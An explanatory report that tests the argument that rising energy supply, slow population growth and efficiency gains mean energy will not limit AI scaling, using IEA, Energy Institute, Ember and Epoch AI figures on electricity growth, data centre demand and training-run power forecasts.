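# Will energy limit the scaling of AI? World energy growth, model efficiency and the growth of AI's power demand

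## The argument and the quantities it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems use electricity to perform calculations. For more than a decade, developers have made these systems more capable largely by scaling them, which means building larger models, training them on more data and using more compute. Compute is an amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The calculations run on chips in data centres, which are buildings full of servers. As data centres have multiplied, people have begun to worry about their carbon emissions and their effect on local electricity bills. People also worry that if each generation of models needs more electricity than the last, a shortage of energy could stop the scaling.

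One reassuring answer goes like this:

1. The world's energy output is rising.
2. The world's population is nearly flat, so other needs will grow slowly and leave a surplus.
3. Each AI task needs less energy every year.
4. Therefore energy is unlikely to limit the scaling of AI.

The argument's three premises could all be true and its conclusion still false, because AI's demand for energy may grow faster than the supply.

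No prominent author seems to make the argument in exactly this form. The closest is Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ostrovsky concludes that American power production will "probably" keep up with data centres, but bases this on price. Energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can pay for the chips can most likely pay for the power. Ostrovsky's reasoning doesn't involve population, and it treats efficiency as a saving that larger models and growing demand have so far outweighed.

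The individual premises have better support. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, up 1.7% from 2024, while electricity generation rose by 3%. (An exajoule is about 278 terawatt-hours; a terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a trillion watt-hours.) The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, found the same pattern in *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). Total demand grew more slowly than in 2024, but electricity use kept rising fast.

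The population premise is the weak one, because population growth is only one of several reasons to expect energy use to rise. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* quotes the astrophysicist E. J. Chaisson, who expects energy use to keep rising because population will grow until late this century, poorer countries will get richer, and use per person tends to climb anyway. The word "surplus" can also mislead. Power stations generate roughly what customers use at that moment, apart from what batteries and reservoirs can store, so a year's electricity output roughly equals a year's use, with none left over for AI. There may, however, be spare capacity to generate more.

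The evidence on efficiency is stronger. The IEA estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But the IEA also finds that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks (jobs in which a model works through many steps by itself) can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text answer, and that people are using them more. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres, those built mainly for AI chips, rose by 50% in 2025. Use in all data centres rose by 17%, against 3% for world electricity demand, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

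Percentages make the reply look stronger than it is, though. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which relies on IEA data, gives AI-focused data centres 155 TWh for 2025. A 50% rise to that level means about 52 TWh of new demand, while world generation grew by 855 TWh that year, according to the Energy Institute. Fast growth from a small base can stay harmless for years, but not indefinitely.

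### Units that are easy to confuse

Power is the rate at which energy is used. One gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) for all 8,760 hours of a year is 8.76 TWh, so the 155 TWh a year used by AI-focused data centres is an average draw of about 18 GW. This is consistent with Ostrovsky's statement that AI was using tens of gigawatts worldwide by mid-2026.

Primary energy is all the energy that people take from fuels, sun, wind, water and uranium. Electricity is about a fifth of it (18% in 2024 by Our World in Data's calculation, 19% in 2025 by the Energy Institute's), and data centre servers run only on electricity. One reply in the forum thread *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed or ended by energy decline* points out that oil is mainly a transport fuel and is rarely used to generate electricity. The Energy Institute's tables support this. Oil generated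 711 of the world's 32,202 TWh of electricity in 2025, or about 2%. Producing more oil would therefore raise world energy output but add very little to the electricity available for servers.

Primary energy and electricity can also grow at different rates. The Energy Institute estimates that fuel-burning and nuclear power stations turn 41% of their heat into electricity, so one TWh of electricity from such a plant takes about 2.4 TWh of primary energy. One TWh from a solar farm counts as one TWh of primary energy. A country that replaces coal with solar can therefore generate more electricity while its primary energy use stays flat or falls. This makes growth in primary energy a poor guide to how much electricity AI could have.

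Capacity is the most power that a plant can generate or a building can draw, and actual output or use is usually well below it. The world added 511 GW of solar capacity in 2025, which would generate almost 4,500 TWh in a year at full output, but solar generation rose by only 650 TWh. Panels that came online in December contributed little to that year's total, but night and cloud explain most of the gap. On the demand side, the IEA notes that data centres often start with oversized grid connections and add servers gradually. Multiplying announced gigawatts by the 8,760 hours in a year therefore overestimates the electricity generated or used.

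AI uses energy both for training, the calculation that produces a model from data, and for inference, the calculation a finished model does each time someone uses it. Our World in Data thinks inference probably uses more energy than training. It cites Epoch AI's estimate that training Grok 4, a large model xAI released in July 2025, took 0.31 TWh, about 0.2% of AI's total for the year. Inference may well use more, but the Grok 4 figure can't show this because it covers one model from one developer, and final training runs are only part of the computing that goes into developing models. Ostrovsky reports that these runs made up less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, with much of the rest going to experiments and unreleased models.

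### AI's electricity in 2025

The IEA's estimates, as Our World in Data sets them against total generation, place AI as follows.

| | TWh in 2025 | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | 155 | 0.5% |
| Other data centres | 330 | 1.0% |
| All data centres | 485 | 1.5% |
| World electricity generation | about 31,800 | 100% |

Our World in Data estimates that AI uses 0.1% to 0.2% of the world's primary energy. The upper figure is roughly what results if fuel-burning plants supply all of AI's electricity. Generating 155 TWh at 41% efficiency takes about 380 TWh of fuel, and the world uses about 177,000 TWh of primary energy. The 155 TWh is the electricity used by AI-focused data centres, which only approximates AI's electricity use because the line between these and other data centres is not clear-cut, and ordinary data centres also run some AI.

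The Energy Institute publishes a figure of 788 TWh for all data centres, about 60% above the IEA's. It comes from the market-data firm S&P Global. Our World in Data attributes much of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which it says S&P counts and the IEA leaves out. Mining probably uses 150 to 200 TWh a year, enough to explain between half and two-thirds of the gap. The Energy Institute doesn't mention mining in its notes on method, so this explanation rests on Our World in Data's reading.

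The remaining difference between the S&P and IEA estimates is probably due to method. S&P starts from a database of installed data centres, estimates how much of their computing power is in use, then multiplies by an allowance for cooling and other overhead and by an assumed running time. A modest error in the assumed rate of use therefore carries through to the total. The IEA tries to estimate the consumption of the equipment and its cooling more directly, but its method also involves plenty of uncertainty. Neither publishes enough detail for an outsider to judge which estimate is more accurate.

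The disagreement matters less to the argument about scaling than its size suggests. S&P's series grew by 20% in 2025 and the IEA's by 17%, and at that pace the IEA's total would reach S&P's present level in about three years. On both estimates, data centres use a small share of the world's electricity. The share calculated from the Energy Institute's figures is 2.4%, within the 2–3% that S&P Global gives, and BOFIT's *Weekly Review 28/2026* (2026), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, rounds it to 2%. The Energy Institute's table has no separate line for AI, so it can't be used to check the 155 TWh.

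### An equation for AI's electricity

One identity connects the premises to the totals:

AI electricity = number of tasks × compute per task × electricity per unit of compute

AI's electricity use in watt-hours per year is tasks per year × FLOP per task × watt-hours per FLOP. The last term has to include all the electricity the data centre uses, for cooling and lighting as well as chips. According to Ostrovsky, less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips, so counting only the chips would miss more than half of the electricity.

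Some rough numbers show how the terms behave. Ostrovsky puts a chatbot's answer at about 100 trillion FLOP (10¹⁴). Our World in Data cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT query. Dividing one by the other gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ Wh per FLOP. A billion such answers a day for a year would then use

3.65 × 10¹¹ tasks × 10¹⁴ FLOP × 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ Wh ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹ Wh,

or 0.11 TWh. That is less than a thousandth of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025, so short chat answers can't be what fills them. Now let every one of those tasks be an agentic request with reasoning, for which the IEA estimates around 50 Wh in the chips alone. The total becomes 18 TWh. The number of tasks hasn't changed.

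The same equation applies to training if a training run is treated as one very large task. Ostrovsky gives a figure of about 10²⁶ FLOP for training a recent frontier model, as much compute as a trillion chatbot answers require.

Better models and software cut the compute that a given task needs (algorithmic efficiency), and better chips and cooling cut the electricity used per unit of compute (hardware efficiency). The third premise is about the product of these two quantities, which is the electricity needed for a fixed task. It does not cover how many tasks people will want done, or what happens when they move from asking short questions to handing over a day's programming.

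The IEA's figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI work grew in 2025. Suppose that the energy needed for a fixed task fell tenfold that year across all AI work. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 1.5-fold, so the amount of work, measured in those fixed tasks, would have grown fifteenfold. Major providers reported three times as many active users, so work per user would have grown fivefold, through more tasks or heavier ones. The assumption is generous, because the tenfold figure describes individual tasks and some of the electricity went to training. Even so, AI work must have grown very fast for total electricity use to rise while energy per task fell.

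### Four meanings of "constraint"

People who disagree about whether energy will limit AI are often talking about different limits.

The most drastic limit would be a physical ceiling, where the world cannot produce the energy at any price. The argument is strong here. Ten times the 2025 consumption of AI-focused data centres would be about 5% of present world electricity. Chaisson's ultimate limit, the point at which waste heat from energy use warms the planet by about 3°C, is up to a thousand years away. The Atlantic's *The False AI Energy Crisis* quotes Jonathan Koomey, a researcher who has long studied data centres, as saying that the United States has no energy crisis and no explosive growth in national electricity demand. US generation rose by 3.2% in 2025, which is consistent with his view. But in the Energy Institute's tables, the extra electricity that US data centres used that year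 equals nearly half of that increase, so his remark is less reassuring than when he made it.

Energy can also become a constraint if its price rises. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, argues that energy is hard to replace with labour or capital, so a lasting rise in its real price reduces productivity and growth. That argument is about whole economies, but if Ostrovsky is right that chips cost much more than the power to run them, a price that closes an aluminium smelter might barely affect an AI company. Higher energy output and better efficiency both help, but neither guarantees that prices won't rise.

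The argument does little to rule out delays, because it doesn't consider when or where power will be available. Even if the world generates enough power each year, a particular site may get its power two years after its chips arrive. This is more likely because data centres cluster in a few regions. The IEA reports that slow grid connections have already pushed American developers towards building gas-fired plants on their own sites.

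Finally, energy may make AI grow more slowly than it otherwise would. The IEA expects data centres to use roughly twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, but it also says that bottlenecks in energy equipment, chips and other supplies have made faster near-term scenarios less likely. This constraint is the hardest to detect, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have grown without it. If an industry doubled its electricity use every two years, but would have doubled it every year with unlimited power, energy would be seriously limiting its growth even though energy statistics would show it growing very fast.

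## How much new energy the world produces, and what slow population growth adds

World energy supply grew by about 10 exajoules in 2025. Renewables added 3.3 exajoules, oil 2.5, natural gas 2.4, coal 1.1, nuclear 0.4 and hydropower 0.1, according to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports lower growth of 8 exajoules, or 1.3%. China accounted for the largest share of that growth and the United States for nearly a quarter.

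By the first of these counts, oil, gas and coal provided about 60% of the new energy, but they provided none of the new electricity. *Global Electricity Review 2026*, a report from the energy think tank Ember (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), found that generation from fossil fuels fell by 38 TWh in 2025 while world electricity demand rose by 849 TWh. Growth in solar generation met three-quarters of that rise.

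| Source | Generation in 2025 (TWh) | Change from 2024 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10,476 | −63 |
| Gas | 6,919 | +36 |
| Hydropower | 4,437 | +3 |
| Nuclear | 2,812 | +35 |
| Solar | 2,778 | +636 |
| Wind | 2,715 | +205 |
| Other (by subtraction) | about 1,640 | −3 |
| World | 31,779 | +849 |

Electricity matters more for AI than total energy does, and the IEA expects its use to grow faster. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (mid-2026) forecasts that demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, after 3% in 2025. That would raise world consumption from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027. (The IEA's 2025 figure is about a tenth below the total in the table, probably because it excludes grid losses and power stations' own use.) The acceleration is milder than recent annual figures suggest, because severe heatwaves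 and an extra day raised demand in 2024 and made growth fall more sharply in 2025. Fulghum and colleagues estimate that without these effects growth was about 3.3% in 2024 and 3% in 2025.

Most of the new electricity goes to one country. The table below combines 2025 figures from Fulghum and colleagues with the IEA's growth forecasts for 2026.

| | Demand in 2025 (TWh) | Change from 2024 (TWh) | Use per person (MWh a year) | Forecast growth, 2026 |
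|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,573 | +503 | 7.5 | 5.5% |
| United States | 4,536 | +131 | 13.1 | close to 2% |
| India | 2,083 | +49 | 1.4 | 7% |
| World | 31,779 | +849 | 3.9 | 3.6% |

China accounted for 59% of the world's growth and the United States for about 15%. Estimates differ more for the United States than for the world. The IEA puts the growth in American demand in 2025 at about 2%, while Fulghum and colleagues put it at 3%.

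### Testing the population premise

The world's population is still growing, contrary to the second premise of the reassuring argument, which was that population is nearly flat and so other needs will grow slowly. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that it will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas, which have 28% of the world's people. Most of the remaining growth will come from the large number of young people alive today, whose children will add to the population even if each woman has only about two. This makes the near-term projections fairly safe.

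The world's population is growing slowly, though. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025), which uses United Nations data, reports an increase of 69 million people, or 0.8%, in the year to October 2025, compared with about 1.2% a year at the start of the 2000s. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses the same data, gives a growth rate of 0.83% for 2026 and projects a fall to 0.5% by 2046.

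How much of the growth in electricity does this explain? Total demand is the number of people multiplied by the average use per person, so the growth rates combine as

1 + growth in demand = (1 + growth in population) × (1 + growth in use per person).

In 2026, demand is forecast to grow by 3.6% and population by 0.83%. Dividing 1.036 by 1.0083 gives 1.027, so use per person grows by about 2.7%. Population growth accounts for a little under a quarter of the increase in demand, and higher use per person accounts for the rest. For 2025, with growth of 3% in demand and 0.8% in population, population growth accounts for a little over a quarter.

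Growth of 3.6% on electricity demand of 28,600 TWh is about 1,030 TWh. If the population had stopped growing at the end of 2025 and use per person still rose by 2.7%, demand would grow by about 790 TWh. That is still more than the past decade's average growth of 700 TWh a year, as reported in the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026).

Even this split overstates population growth's contribution, because it treats every additional person as an average user. Much of the world's population growth is in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, where people use far less. In sub-Saharan Africa about 600 million people still have no reliable electricity, and the IEA finds that use per person there has hardly changed in 30 years. The 69 million people added in a year would need about 100 TWh if each used as much as the average Indian, compared with about 270 TWh at the world average.

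China, which uses most of the world's new electricity, is the clearest evidence that a flat population need not leave a surplus. Its population has begun to shrink, but its electricity demand has still grown by 6.2% a year over the past decade. As recently as 2008, the average person in China used less electricity than the world average, and now uses nearly twice as much. None of the 503 TWh that China added in 2025 came from population growth.

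In the United States, by contrast, the population kept growing after 2005 but total electricity demand barely moved, because each person used less. Use per person had peaked that year at 13,700 kilowatt-hours. The IEA attributes about 15 years of stagnant electricity demand in rich countries to more efficient equipment and a shift away from heavy industry. It expects American use per person to pass its 2005 peak by 2030.

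Slower population growth helps a little. If population were still growing at 1.2% a year, with the same growth in use per person, the world's electricity demand would grow by roughly 110 TWh a year more than it does now. That is about twice what AI-focused data centres added in 2025. But the slowdown from 1.2% to 0.8% has already happened, and recent demand figures include its effect. The next slowdown, to 0.5%, will take about twenty years, so it won't make much difference to AI's power supply this decade.

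### Who uses the new electricity

Most of the growth in demand comes from something other than population growth. In 2025 buildings accounted for nearly 45% of the increase in electricity demand, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Industry came second, and transport contributed just over 10%. Data centres, which the IEA counts among buildings, added about 70 TWh of the total increase of roughly 800 TWh. Fulghum and colleagues estimate that electric vehicles added almost as much, 66 TWh.

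Most of this growth comes from people and firms using electricity for things they previously did with fuel or didn't do at all. A family that buys its first air conditioner raises demand even if the population stays the same. In Guangdong, a province in southern China, each degree above 35°C now adds 3 to 5 GW to the grid's load. In India, the IEA expects cooling to make up more than a fifth of demand growth to 2030. Chinese factories that make machinery, solar panels and batteries have replaced steel and cement as a source of growth. Many of their products are exported, so the factories' electricity use depends partly on customers abroad and only loosely on China's population.

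The IEA expects emerging and developing economies to take about 80% of the world's new electricity to 2030, with China alone taking nearly half. Incomes in these countries are rising, and electricity use per person is mostly well below the American level. If India's use per person rose to today's world average, with no change in population, India would need about 3,700 TWh more a year, over four times the world's entire growth in 2025. Nobody expects this by 2030, but use per person in these countries could grow a lot before it reached the current level in rich countries.

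A rough calculation for the rest of the decade shows how much room data centres would take. If world demand grows by 3.6% a year from 28,600 TWh, then by 2030 it reaches

28,600 TWh × 1.036⁵ ≈ 34,100 TWh,

an increase of about 5,500 TWh. The IEA's projection that data centres will roughly double their use by 2030 amounts to about 8% of that. Population growth of 0.8% a year would take about 1,160 TWh, or 21%, if each new person used the world average. If each used only as much as the average Indian, it would take about 480 TWh, close to the projected growth of data centres. In both cases at least 70% of the increase goes to higher use per person in everything other than data centres.

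That 8% partly supports the reassuring argument, since the world could meet this projection with a small part of its new generation. But the other 92% is already allocated in the forecast to factories, cars, air conditioners and other uses. AI companies could get more electricity only by outbidding other customers or by having more power plants built than forecast.

The total increase is also uncertain. If demand grew at 2.8% a year, the average of the past decade, the world would add about 4,200 TWh instead of 5,500, a difference nearly three times the projected growth of data centres. Lower demand from other customers might leave some plants with spare capacity, but developers would probably also build fewer new ones.

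Europe has had slack of this kind. Industrial electricity use in the European Union fell by about 6% in both 2022 and 2023, when high prices caused energy-intensive factories to cut production, and the IEA doesn't expect total demand to return to its 2021 level before 2028. The production cuts freed some generating capacity, but they resulted from an energy crisis, and high prices also discourage new industries.

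### How fast China and the United States are building

China's record is better evidence than a demand forecast of how quickly the world could add supply if it had to. According to Fulghum and colleagues, China installed 378 GW of solar panels in 2025, more than the United States' total of 274 GW. It also installed 119 GW of wind turbines, compared with 5.6 GW in the United States, where the last two years were the slowest for wind in a decade. India installed more solar than the United States for the first time.

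Building at this speed depends partly on practice. Chinese grid companies and manufacturers have had to meet demand growth of 6% a year. American demand grew by well under 1% a year over the previous decade, so utilities there had little reason to build much more than replacements for old plants. The IEA now expects demand to grow by about 420 TWh over five years in the United States and by about 2,600 TWh in China.

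Comparing capacity in gigawatts makes China's lead look larger than it is, because a gigawatt of solar generates much less over a year than a gigawatt of gas or nuclear. American solar panels generated 389 TWh in 2025 from 274 GW of capacity, which is 1.4 TWh per gigawatt, or about 16% of full output. The true yield is somewhat higher, because some panels started during the year. The 274 GW is also the panels' own rating, which is more than they deliver to the grid after conversion to alternating current. A nuclear reactor running at 90% of full output, which is typical in the United States, generates about 7.9 TWh per gigawatt. A gas plant running at 60% generates about 5.3 TWh, and could generate more if its owner ran it longer.

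If China's 378 GW of new panels produced as much per gigawatt as American panels do, they would generate about 540 TWh a year, the same as about 68 GW of reactors. That is still a very large amount to build in one year. China's electricity use grew about four times as much as that of the United States in 2025, a large lead but a smaller one than the solar and wind figures suggest.

Data centres run at night, so the timing of new supply matters as well as the annual total. Batteries can move solar power from midday to the evening, and the world installed about 250 gigawatt-hours of them in 2025. If these batteries all charged and emptied once a day, they would move about 91 TWh a year, or 14% of 2025's new solar generation, up from 5% in 2022. The 2025 share was about 20% in the United States, 53% in Australia and 76% in Chile. These are upper limits, since operators also use batteries for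 other jobs, such as keeping the grid's frequency steady. Battery costs fell by 20% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, so the share will probably keep rising.

Some places do have surplus electricity at midday. In the first half of 2026, wholesale electricity prices were below zero for around 20% of hours in California and South Australia, and 17% in Spain, according to the IEA. A negative price means that generators pay someone to take their power. This surplus is the closest thing to the spare electricity that slow population growth is supposed to free up, but it comes from solar panels and has little to do with population. A data centre that needs steady power can use it only with batteries or a second source for the other hours.

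### What could slow supply

The largest recent disruption came from the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, closed in late February 2026, temporarily cutting off nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled to a liquid for shipping. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose to their highest since the energy crisis of 2022–2023. In the second quarter, average wholesale electricity prices in the European Union and Japan were more than 30% higher than a year earlier. Several countries burned more coal. Pakistan and Bangladesh, which depend on imported LNG and can't easily pay more for it, took emergency measures that cut electricity use.

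The damage to world totals from the strait's closure looks modest so far. Fulghum and colleagues estimate that all the LNG shipped through the strait in 2025 could have generated about 550 TWh, less than the growth in solar generation that year. In the middle of 2026 the IEA expected gas-fired generation to stay roughly flat for the year and renewables to grow by more than 8%. Its forecast of 3.6% growth in electricity demand for 2026 matches the yearly average it had forecast for the rest of the decade before the strait closed. The IEA warned that continued fighting could still weaken the world economy and so lower electricity demand. That would be a bad sign for supply, because it would mean that some people could no longer afford power.

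The United States largely escaped the shock, with wholesale electricity prices almost unchanged from a year earlier. That matters for AI because American developers are turning to gas for their own power plants. But American gas isn't reliably cheap. According to the Energy Institute, US gas prices rose by 50% in 2025, before the war, and power companies switched back to coal. Gas-fired generation fell by 63 TWh that year even though total demand rose. American LNG exports also grew by 27%, and US gas prices may follow foreign prices more closely as the country becomes able to export more.

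In some countries, weather can reduce the power supply as much as a gas shock does. In 2025, droughts and low water cut hydropower output by 43 TWh in the European Union and 25 TWh in Brazil. Since 2010, the world's hydropower capacity has grown by 43% but its output by only 29%. The IEA warned of a strong El Niño in 2026. This warming of the Pacific tends to raise the need for cooling and reduce wind and hydropower in Latin America and Southeast Asia.

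A longer-term risk is that so much of the growth in electricity depends on solar power and on China. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that renewables will add about 1,000 TWh a year to 2030, over 600 TWh of it from solar. China installed 58% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025, and in June of that year it moved new projects from guaranteed prices to market ones. Its production of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, also fell in 2025 for the first time since 2013, as manufacturers tried to end a glut. Panels are plentiful for now, as China had about 165 GW of unsold stock at the end of 2024. A fall in Chinese installation would still sharply reduce the world's growth in electricity, but it would have little effect on the supply of an American data centre, which depends more on gas turbines and on a connection to the local grid.

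## How training and inference turn into demand for power

A large training run needs a great deal of power in one place for a few months. Inference needs power continuously, but it consists of billions of separate jobs, which a company can spread over many data centres.

### The power of one training run

Five numbers determine how much power a training run needs: the total compute, the length of the run, the rated speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieves in practice (its utilisation), and the power used per chip, including everything around the chip. They combine as

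number of chips = total compute ÷ (length of run × speed per chip × utilisation)

power = number of chips × power per chip

Utilisation is well below 100%, largely because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Grok 3, a model xAI released in February 2025, is a good worked example because *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) gives rough estimates for every input. Epoch AI wrote this white paper for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit.

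1. Grok 3 took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its training may have lasted about 120 days, or 1.04 × 10⁷ seconds. The run therefore averaged about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
2. xAI used Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that most developers then used. Large runs typically achieve 30–40% of the rated speed. At 40%, each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
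3. Dividing the total speed by the speed per chip gives about 96,000 chips.
4. An H100 has a power rating of 700 watts. Its share of the server brings that to about 1,275 watts, and the other overheads of a large cluster bring it to about 1,500. For 96,000 chips that makes about 145 megawatts (MW).

The real cluster had at least 100,000 H100s and a peak capacity of around 150 MW, so the formula's estimate is close. But Epoch AI probably calculated Grok 3's compute from the number of chips and the running time, so the match is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks.

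The formula is more useful for seeing how much each input matters. At 30% utilisation, the same run would need about 129,000 chips and 190 MW. Stretching the original 120-day run to 240 days would halve the power but leave the energy unchanged. The original run would use about 0.43 TWh if the site drew its full 150 MW throughout, or 0.30 TWh if it drew 70% of its rated power, which EPRI gives as a typical average for AI servers.

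### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW

Growth rates follow the same logic. If utilisation and overheads stay the same, then

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in length of run × growth in hardware efficiency).

In EPRI's example, compute quadruples each year, while runs get 26% longer and chips get 40% more efficient. Power demand therefore grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, each year. The white paper's direct estimate for the largest training runs since 2018 is annual growth by a factor of 2.2.

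GPT-4 and Grok 3 show the same split. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a cluster that drew about 22 MW. Grok 3, released two years later, took 20 times as much compute to train but only about seven times as much power. Its training run was about a quarter longer, which explains part of the difference, and the remaining factor of 2.3 must have come mostly from hardware that did more calculation per watt.

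To forecast the power of the largest run in 2030, EPRI estimated each growth rate separately.

| | Past growth per year | Assumed growth per year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 times |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.26 to 1.4 times | 1.33 to 1.52 times |
| Length of runs | 1.26 to 1.5 times | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| Resulting power | 2.2 times | 2.2 to 2.9 times |

The higher efficiency figure assumes that developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the calculation per watt. EPRI then drew random values from the three ranges many times over and combined them, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The middle result was growth of 2.6 times a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. EPRI's trend line for the largest runs stood at about 80 MW at the start of 2025. Five years of growth from there gives

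80 MW × 2.2⁵ ≈ 4.1 GW and 80 MW × 2.9⁵ ≈ 16.4 GW,

which matches EPRI's range of 4 to 16 GW for a single run in 2030. The range is wide because small differences in yearly growth compound. It also depends on the starting point. Grok 3's own 150 MW would nearly double both ends.

Power grows faster in most of this forecast than it did in the past because EPRI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly. Many already last around 100 days. If a run takes longer than an estimated 14 to 15 months, a rival could start later with better chips and methods, finish on the same day and have the better model. If runs can't get much longer, developers have to use more chips at once to keep compute growing at the same pace.

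That step is the weakest in the argument. A developer whose runs can't get longer might accept slower growth in compute, as EPRI acknowledges, and better chips might lead to larger runs instead of lower power. EPRI therefore also extends the 2.2-fold trend unchanged, which gives a result near the bottom of the range. In a separate dataset of AI supercomputers, which measures the power of clusters directly, power grew only 1.95 times a year. Starting from the same 80 MW, that rate would lead to about 2.3 GW in 2030. However, some of those supercomputers were built for science, so the dataset may be a poor guide to the largest commercial clusters.

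The forecast describes how much power developers would want if they kept scaling. EPRI didn't model in detail whether anyone could supply that much, and it considers the upper end less likely to be achievable.

### What companies have built since

Data centres have kept pace with the forecast so far. Since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single AI site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a collection of its research updated in September 2026. That is a growth rate of 2.3 times a year, almost the same as the earlier trend for training runs.

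Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. The record for power has grown more slowly, at 2.3 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that computing per watt at the record site rose about 43% a year, close to the 40% annual improvement that Epoch AI has measured for leading chips.

By these figures, the compute of a single-site run should also grow a little more slowly than EPRI assumed. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and runs get 10–20% longer each year, compute grows 3.6- to 3.9-fold a year, compared with 4.2-fold in the past. To match the past rate, a developer would have to train across several sites or lengthen runs by almost 30% a year.

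By November 2026 the computing hardware at one site had passed a gigawatt of power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW, xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. These figures exclude cooling and other loads, which add roughly 20–40%. Abilene's total is therefore about 1.0 to 1.15 GW, close to the 1.2 GW that EPRI listed as planned for the site in 2026. Epoch AI estimates many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

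Current construction points to slower growth after November 2026. The largest site Epoch AI expects is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Growth from 1,037 MW to 2,263 MW over those roughly 18 months is a doubling every 16 months. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3,600 MW in the same period. But Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, so a larger or faster project could still appear. Even 2,263 MW would be enough for the 1 to 2 GW run that EPRI forecasts for 2028.

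The owner of a large site may use it for many jobs at once, so the site's size doesn't prove that a large training run took place there. There is much less evidence about the runs than about the sites. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's estimates, lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It puts GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later, at about a sixth of the compute of OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so larger runs may well have taken place. Still, GPT-5 suggests that a newer model doesn't have to take a larger training run, even while its developer is adding data centres.

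### Why experiments use more compute than final runs

The largest training runs use little of AI's total power. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide AI capacity reached about 30 GW at the end of 2025, so a 150 MW run would have taken about 0.5% of it. Final runs also use a minority of research and development compute, as Ostrovsky's figures showed.

Before a model's final training run, researchers train and compare many smaller models to choose its design, mix of training data and many other settings, because they can't calculate the best choices in advance. A hundred experiments that each use 3% of the final run's compute would together use three times as much compute as the final run. Companies also train some full-sized models that they never release because the results are disappointing.

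Clusters are also too expensive to leave idle. If a training run takes 100 days, the owner will want to use the cluster for experiments, smaller models or inference during the other 265 days of the year. A training cluster is therefore a fairly constant load on the grid, even though each run is temporary.

The split of AI's power between development and use is less clear. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each took roughly a third. The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* quotes the IEA as finding that the balance has "already shifted decisively from training to inference". The two estimates may cover different companies. Only a few firms train the largest models, while thousands of others just run them, so inference should have a larger share worldwide than at the leading developers. OpenAI, for example, reportedly expected to spend $3 billion on training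 compute in 2024, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research.

The split affects where the power has to be. Inference and small experiments don't need large connected clusters, while the biggest training runs do.

### From users to electricity

For inference, the identity from the start of the report can be broken down further. Language models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. The electricity for inference is then

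users × tasks per user × tokens per task × electricity per token.

Short chat answers use very little of AI's electricity, as the earlier example of a billion answers a day showed. Even if simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

Slides from the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) conclude that today's investment makes sense only if people start using AI in much more energy-intensive ways. Generating simple text takes so little energy that the electricity data centres now use could produce more text in a year than all the world's adults could read. The IEA expects agents to be one of the main new uses.

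This is why multiplying the energy of one query by growth in users gives a poor forecast, as the data centre researcher David Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026*. The number of users may double while tokens per task rise a thousandfold. Agents also increase the load on ordinary processors, storage and networks, which estimates based only on AI chips leave out. Amazon told investors in early 2026 that agents were driving "massive" demand for ordinary processors.

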